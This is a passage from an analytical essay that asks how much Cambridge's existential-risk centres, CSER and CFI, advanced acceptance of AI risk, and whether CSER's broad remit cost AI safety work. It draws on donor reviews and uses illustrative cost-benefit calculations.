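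In April 2015 Price told Hebden that AI risk had become much more mainstream over the previous two years, "partly thanks to CSER". But those two years also included *Superintelligence*, the warnings by Hawking and Musk, and the Puerto Rico conference. One would expect the change he noticed whether CSER had mattered a good deal or barely at all.

Timing can't rule out a delayed effect, which would most likely have come through Hawking. He worked at Cambridge, had joined CSER's board by August 2013, and put his name to the article in *The Independent* the following May. Perhaps the centre turned his general interest into a public commitment. But Tegmark and Russell were also authors, and either could have recruited him. The four authors' emails from early 2014 would probably settle the question.

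### Places and subjects to compare

AI risk also gained ground where Cambridge had no part. DeepMind's founders had dealings with both MIRI and FHI by 2011, and the AAAI's leaders had organised their own discussion before CSER existed. But these groups were unusually interested in the subject, and the idea might not have spread as easily among officials or ordinary academics without Cambridge.

A comparison between countries would be better, but nobody seems to have made one that could isolate Cambridge's effect. Newspapers around the world reported CSER's launch, Bostrom's book sold internationally, and ChatGPT was available in most countries within months, so a researcher would struggle to find a country with good AI scientists that had missed only the Cambridge publicity. She could instead ask AI researchers when they first took the danger seriously, and compare answers from universities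 whose staff had close contact with CSER to answers from similar universities whose staff had none.

Oxford is a rougher comparison. FHI had been there for seven years by 2012, yet some people in Cambridge still worried that Tallinn's subject was too strange for a public lecture. Oxford's philosophers may not have been impressed either, since an academic from another department told Ough that they "didn't have much regard" for FHI. FHI's standing rose sharply only after Bostrom published a successful book and AI began to improve quickly.

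In 2015 Rees still hoped that people would come to see the risks of AI and synthetic biology, both of which CSER studies, as no less mainstream than climate change. Public attention has since risen much more for AI than for synthetic biology. ChatGPT and the warnings from AI companies can explain that difference, but Cambridge's name can't, because both subjects had it behind them.

### Who gets the credit

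People outside the founders' circle usually credit somebody else. Altman praised Bostrom's book, and Dietterich and Horvitz mentioned luminaries. When FHI closed, 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down* said FHI and Bostrom had "taught the world to fear" existential risks from AI. The Decoder credited him in a headline, *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

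Sandberg wrote that FHI was not the only early actor on many of its subjects, and that its associates had often done most of the work of building new fields. His account was more careful than the usual report of an institute's closure, which tends to exaggerate the institute's importance.

No AI researcher, official or journalist outside the founders' circle seems to have said publicly that the Cambridge centres changed their mind about AI risk. The people who supported Cambridge's claims in the 2021 research assessment described particular policy decisions rather than a change in their beliefs about AI. Naughton came closest. Tallinn's lecture made him take the question a little more seriously, but that was nine months before the University announced CSER.

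This silence is only moderate evidence against Cambridge's influence. People remember the book that convinced them better than the reasons they felt free to pick it up. A professor who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 might not have known that CSER's existence had made the subject seem less odd. However, if nobody noticed this effect, CSER's supporters can claim it without much fear of contradiction.

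Price claimed less in 2024 than he had in 2015. He pictured neglected ideas on a rotating turntable, where some forces push them towards a light over the middle and others throw them off the edge. He thought AI risk had moved inwards especially dramatically, but said only that Cambridge might have played a part, mainly in the early stages.

The evidence fits this estimate better than his earlier one. CSER's best opportunity came between its launch in November 2012 and the spring of 2014, when few famous people were talking about AI risk and a Cambridge centre was still a novelty. After that, many more famous people joined the founders in talking about it.

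### A few months or two years

Suppose that Cambridge did bring acceptance forward. How much that was worth depends on how far it did so, and on how much changes once a subject becomes respectable. In its simplest form,

*G* = *t* × *F*

where *G* is the extra research money the field receives, *t* is the number of years by which acceptance comes early, and *F* is the extra money that acceptance brings each year.

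For illustration, let *F* be £5 million. This is a guess, but the two grants FHI received in 2017 and 2018 came to nearly £15 million, more than three times what its main sources had given it in the previous eleven years. The grants and donations the University listed for CSER, some of which ran to 2023, total about £8.6 million. Donors could have given that money directly to people already working on AI risk, so it makes a fair comparison.

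| Acceptance comes early by | Extra research money | Compared with CSER's £8.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | £0 | Nothing |
| 3 months | £1.25 million | About a seventh |
| 21 months | £8.75 million | About the same |
| 2 years | £10 million | Slightly more |

Cambridge looks like a poor way to support work on AI risk if it brought acceptance forward by three months, and a reasonably good one if it did so by two years. If *F* were £50 million, even three months would bring £12.5 million and easily justify the cost. The calculation understates CSER's value by leaving out the centre's research and assuming that its donors would otherwise have supported work on AI. It may also overstate that value, because *t* could be negative. If the "Terminator centre" headlines put some scientists off, Cambridge delayed acceptance among them.

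No one can measure *t*, but it has a rough upper limit. Bostrom had been working on his book since 2009 and would very probably have published it in 2014 without Cambridge's help. If the book and the other warnings of that year would have changed opinion anyway, Cambridge could have brought the change forward by at most about twenty months, and only if opinion had shifted as soon as the University announced the centre, which it didn't. A gain of a few months is therefore more likely than one of two years, unless CSER made the 2014 warnings much more effective.

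## What a broad remit cost in attention to AI

Much of the £8.6 million in that calculation paid for research on subjects other than AI, such as engineered diseases and the loss of species. CFI worked only on AI, but it took up many ethical questions that have little to do with catastrophe. A donor who cared only about AI risk might complain that the centres spread their staff, money and attention over so many subjects that too little was left for AI risk. That complaint is justified only if the same people or money would otherwise have gone to AI safety.

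### How much of the work was about AI

The obvious measure for CSER is the share of its staff, papers and money devoted to AI. For CFI, it is the share devoted to catastrophic risk rather than to AI ethics in general. Neither centre seems to have published these figures, but rough counts are possible for CSER. The table counts a job or a piece of work as AI only if its title or a published description shows that AI is its main subject, so a book with a few pages on AI doesn't count.

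| What the count covers | Date | Total | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | 2017 | About $750,000 | A bit less than half |
| Works led by CSER researchers, from a review for donors | 2018 | 8 | 1 |
| Publications cited for advice on particular subjects, in evidence to Parliament | About 2021 | 8 | 2 |
| Members' job titles that name a subject | 2021 or later | 3 | 1 |

The budget figure is an estimate by Larks, a pseudonymous analyst with a job in finance who reviewed AI safety organisations for donors every year from 2016 to 2021. The 2018 count is based on that year's review. The one work on AI was a modification of the computer game *Civilization V* that let players research superintelligence. The others included a book by Rees about the future, a paper on geoengineering, several on how science deals with unconventional ideas, and one on decision theory that might help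 people understand AI systems. Counting the decision theory paper and two AI publications that CSER researchers wrote with people elsewhere would raise the total to four out of ten.

*Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, describes CSER's policy advice on six subjects: biotechnology, AI, climate diplomacy, disaster response, responsible investment and defence procurement. Of the eight publications it cites for this advice, two are on AI, though the one on procurement may also deal with military AI.

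The job titles come from CSaP's list of 18 CSER members, some of them only affiliates. The list is undated but can't be older than 2021, because it includes Jessica Bland, whom CSER hired that year. Fifteen of the titles name no subject, and the other three name AI, health security and food security. Titles are a poor guide to who works on AI, since John Burden and Haydn Belfield have both written about it and neither has it in his title.

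These counts are very small and measure different things in different years, but in all of them AI makes up less than half of CSER's work. Since AI dominated the stories about CSER's launch in 2012, it probably got a larger share of CSER's publicity than of its research.

CFI's work on catastrophe is harder to count, because one paper can be about both ethics and catastrophe. In a 2018 paper, for example, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against describing AI development as a race between countries. They presented it at a conference on AI and ethics, but a race is dangerous partly because it could lead developers to neglect safety. CFI's master's degrees are in AI ethics, which suggests that catastrophe is the smaller part of its work. But even one-fifth of its main grant of £10 million would be £2 million, more than Templeton's first grant to the whole of CSER.

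### What a donor complained about

Larks judged each organisation by comparing its research in a given year with its budget. In 2016 Larks complained that CSER had existed for several years but had no research on its website. CSER replied that several pieces were in peer review. Larks also understood that CSER had struggled to hire.

The same review credited CSER with helping to win CFI's £10 million, a good return on what donors had spent. But Larks asked whether a second centre in the same city might have the same trouble finding staff. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counted CFI among the new centres whose grants would increase spending in 2017, but also warned that slow hiring could hold spending back.

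CSER published more in 2018, but Larks now said explicitly that its researchers chose a "somewhat eclectic group of research topics" and worried that this made them less effective. Larks had already failed to see how some of the centre's work related to AI safety, such as a paper by Price and his colleague Yang Liu on whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices while still making them. In 2021, Larks agreed with another reviewer, Nuño Sempere, that many CSER researchers were not really focused on the long-term future.

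Larks's donations suggest that breadth was not the main objection. In 2016, 2017 and 2018 Larks chose to donate to Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which also studied several kinds of catastrophe. In 2018 Larks compared it directly with CSER because both were broad and wrote mainly about strategy. Baum's institute looked much better because it may have produced as much while spending only about $117,000 in 2017, roughly a sixth of CSER's budget.

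Larks also stopped giving to MIRI in 2018, although MIRI worked only on AI, because it had decided to keep most of its new research secret and donors could no longer judge it. Larks did give to Baum's institute, which had a broad remit but published a lot. Adam Gleave, another donor interested in AI safety, had also given to it, partly because its work on nuclear war impressed him. Such donors' main objection to CSER was that it seemed expensive for what it published.

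Larks had friends at CSER and none at Baum's institute, so personal bias ought to have helped CSER.

### What the reviews left out

Larks warned that the reviews covered work on AI and might be unfair to CSER, which did a lot of other work. The reviews also gave CSER little credit for some of its work on AI. In 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day workshop with CSER on policies for responsible AI development. Larks was wary of giving credit for workshops because outsiders can't easily tell whether they achieved anything, and good ones should lead to papers, which Larks could then assess.

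That rule is sensible for a donor, but it works badly for a centre meant to change what serious people were willing to discuss. A computer scientist who spends four days with philosophers may think better of them afterwards without writing anything. Larks recognised that interest in AI safety had grown a great deal and that it was hard to know whom to credit, so the reviews mostly left out this kind of influence.

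Larks also thought AI safety would advance when good technical papers persuaded AI researchers. Governments would not adopt useful rules on a technical subject until the experts agreed, and early pressure for regulation might make AI researchers see safety as something their opponents wanted to impose on them. On this view, appeals to the general public probably did more harm than good, and CSER's presentation to the House of Lords had little value.

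This disagreement matters more than the number of papers. If AI researchers mainly needed better technical arguments, CSER, made up mostly of philosophers, lawyers and biologists, was the wrong kind of institution, however much time it spent on AI. If they needed to see that other respectable people took the subject seriously, CSER could help without publishing much.

In 2017, the plan for the *Civilization* game seemed to Larks to be the kind of popular project that could damage the field's credibility. Larks revised that judgement a year later, reporting that the press coverage had been less bad than expected.

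### Why CSER studied so many risks

The founders always intended CSER to cover more than AI. Price had seen no need for sharp lines between kinds of risk, and the other risks on CSER's list were worth studying in their own right. In his interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the centre concentrated on dangers that people were making worse. A supervolcano last came close to wiping out humanity about 70,000 years ago, and there is no reason to think the next one is more likely this century than in any other. Nuclear weapons, new biotechnology and the destruction of other species are recent, and people can do something about them.

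He also said AI was not yet capable enough to threaten humanity, but might be in 20 to 50 years. Nuclear weapons could already kill hundreds of millions of people, so a centre concerned with extinction would have needed a strong reason to ignore them and focus on AI systems that did not yet exist.

Neglect could be such a reason. Thousands of scientists study climate change, so one more at CSER may add very little, while one more person working on the control of AI in 2015 would have been a noticeable addition to a very small group. In 2018 Larks was willing to mention research on other existential risks but excluded climate change because so many people already worked on it. This is a good argument against some of CSER's choices, but a weaker one against work on the most extreme outcomes of climate change, which ordinary climate research may neglect.

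Avin and colleagues offered a different reason for breadth. They called it "dangerously simplistic" to consider hazards one at a time, and divided an extreme risk into three parts:

- damage to a system that people depend on, such as agriculture or the human body;
- some way for the damage to spread around the world;
- a failure to prevent or contain it.

A new disease becomes a global catastrophe only if it kills a large share of the people who catch it, travels along transport networks and spreads faster than governments respond. The same weaknesses also make different hazards more dangerous. A society too divided to agree on the facts in an emergency will handle a pandemic badly, and probably an AI accident too. Repairing that weakness could reduce several risks at once, whereas a technical remedy for one hazard would leave it in place.

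This argument fits some AI risks very well. Amadae, now CSER's director, and Avin wrote in 2019 about what machine learning could do to the control of nuclear weapons, a subject that requires knowledge of both. Competition between companies or countries could also lead them to deploy unsafe systems, and political scientists know more about such competition than programmers do. But the argument applies much less to Price's original worry about a powerful machine that follows badly chosen instructions exactly, because experts on crop failure or volcanoes have little to say about how to write better instructions.

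Some useful work on AI also needed people from outside computer science. In 2021, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield considered whether AI companies that cooperate on safety might break European competition law. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with another responsible project, and to help it, if that project came close to building AGI first. Hua and Belfield argued that such help could be illegal, especially between leading companies late in a race. Larks called the paper excellent. A centre that employed only machine-learning researchers would probably have missed the problem.

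The last argument for breadth is that it attracted funding and allies. Templeton paid for a project on extreme technological risk in general. Dasgupta, who worked on the economics of the natural world, and the conservation biologist Bill Sutherland guided CSER's research on the loss of species. Neither man would have had much reason to join a centre that studied only AI, and a centre without them would have had less support in Cambridge when it needed rooms, money or endorsements.

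### Joining present and future problems

CFI needed a different defence, because critics of its breadth would want it to concentrate on catastrophe. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 argument for joining near-term and long-term concerns can serve as one. If they are right, some of CFI's work on ordinary AI ethics also helps to prevent catastrophe, and counting only its papers on catastrophe would understate its contribution on AI risk.

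Matthijs Maas of CSER and Charlotte Stix made a more political version of the argument in 2021, saying that people who disagree about why AI is dangerous can still support the same rule, as often happens in law. They thought that public quarrels between the two groups damaged the standing of both and made it easier for others to present AI as a race that their country had to win.

Larks was sceptical of this kind of peacemaking. Baum had proposed in 2017 that people who worried about AI, for whatever reason, should see themselves as one group and those who didn't worry as the other. Larks replied that people worried about distant catastrophe spent little time attacking work on present harms, and that most of the hostility came from those focused on present harms. Persuading these critics to stop, Larks argued, would be about as hard as persuading them to worry about catastrophe themselves.

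The 2023 *Nature* editorial supports Larks, because it still treated present and future risks as competing concerns four years after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's article. But their argument was about research, and it could be right even if *Nature*'s editors never accepted it.

Researchers can link almost any work on AI to catastrophe, so it would help to ask whether someone concerned only with catastrophe would have chosen a given project. Such a person would probably choose to study how to check that companies test powerful systems, but probably not how films portray robots, though that might be well worth studying for other reasons.

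### Whether AI safety lost any money

The calculation based on *G* overstates how much money Cambridge diverted from AI safety, because it assumes that everything CSER received would otherwise have gone to that field. The Templeton World Charity Foundation had no obvious plan to fund technical work on AI if CSER had not applied, and the Isaac Newton Trust, which funds research at Cambridge, could hardly have given its grant to MIRI. Any of their money that CSER spent on AI was probably a gain for the subject.

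Tallinn was already a major donor to MIRI before he helped to found CSER, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He clearly wanted to support AI safety and could have given MIRI the money he gave CSER. But he was rich and supported several organisations at once, so funding CSER didn't necessarily reduce what he gave to existing ones.

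The Leverhulme Trust is somewhere in between. It supports research in general, so CFI's £10 million might otherwise have gone to an unrelated subject, such as medieval trade or coral reefs. But Larks listed the trust among the first funders of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell launched at Berkeley in August 2016 to work on keeping AI under human control. This weakens the claim that Leverhulme would never have funded AI safety outside Cambridge.

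The field also lacked good researchers, not just money. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* noted that several important researchers had moved from MIRI, FHI and similar places to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where salaries were higher. Spending on AI safety rose when they moved, but the amount of research may have risen much less. When good researchers are scarce, extra money can raise their salaries without producing more research. A biologist at CSER would not have become an AI safety researcher if the centre had closed, so her work on ecosystems took nobody away from AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is less clear, since his work on climate grants took up time he could have spent on AI.

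### The break-even condition

From the point of view of AI risk alone, CSER was worthwhile if

*S* > *W*

where *S* is the value of the standing that AI risk gained because of Cambridge and *W* is the value of the AI work that people would have done with the same resources but didn't. Considering only money, and assuming that a pound spent on AI is equally useful everywhere,

*W* = *q* × *D* − *A*

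where *D* is what CSER received in donations, *q* is the share of those donations that would otherwise have gone to AI safety, and *A* is what CSER spent on AI from all its sources. Templeton and the Newton Trust don't appear in *D*, because their money would probably have gone to other subjects.

The donations came to £4.8 million, and AI safety may not have lost any money as a result. If CSER spent a quarter of its £8.6 million on AI, or £2.15 million, AI safety lost money only if more than about 45 per cent of the donations would otherwise have gone to it. If CSER spent 45 per cent on AI, in line with Larks's estimate for 2017, that threshold rises to about 80 per cent.

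The next table assumes that the broad remit took some attention away from AI. It keeps the earlier guess that acceptance brings the field an extra £5 million a year. Both sets of numbers are plausible, but they lead to opposite answers.

| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance comes early by | 1 year | 3 months |
| Value of the standing (*S*) | £5 million | £1.25 million |
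| Share of donations that would have gone to AI safety (*q*) | 75% | 100% |
| AI safety's share of the donations without CSER | £3.6 million | £4.8 million |
| Share of CSER's money spent on AI | 30% | 25% |
| CSER's spending on AI (*A*) | £2.6 million | £2.15 million |
| AI work forgone (*W*) | £1 million | £2.65 million |
| Was CSER worthwhile for AI risk? | Yes | No |

In the favourable case, Cambridge had to bring acceptance forward by only about two and a half months to make up for the AI work forgone. In the unfavourable case, it had to do so by a little over six months. The real gain seems most likely to have been a few months, so it may or may not have made up for the lost work.

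Larks would probably object to the assumption that a pound is equally useful everywhere. If a pound spent on AI at CSER bought half as much useful work as a pound spent elsewhere, the loss in the unfavourable case would rise to about £3.7 million. Counting CFI would reduce the loss. If CFI spent a fifth of its Leverhulme grant on catastrophic risk, and Leverhulme would otherwise have given that money to an unrelated subject, AI risk would have gained £2 million. The loss in the unfavourable case would then fall to £650,000, and the Cambridge centres would be worthwhile after all.

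These figures compare having the centres with having none. A donor might reasonably also compare CSER with a Cambridge centre that studied only AI risk, which would have had the university's name too. By that comparison, the broad remit added only whatever standing the narrower centre would have failed to win. Russell's centre at Berkeley, which started with more than $5 million, shows that a university could host a centre for AI risk alone by 2016. But Russell was a leading AI researcher, and the subject had become more respectable by then. CSER's founders would have found it much harder to set up such a centre in 2012, when the press made fun of even their broader proposal.

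The condition also counts CSER's work on other dangers as worthless. A donor who cares only about AI can accept that, but it would be an odd way to judge a centre for the study of existential risk. Avin and colleagues pointed out that before 2020 pandemics worried mainly specialists, as nuclear winter does now, and that a future pandemic could be much deadlier than Covid-19. If CSER's work made Britain even slightly better prepared for one, that could easily be worth more than the two or three million pounds in dispute.
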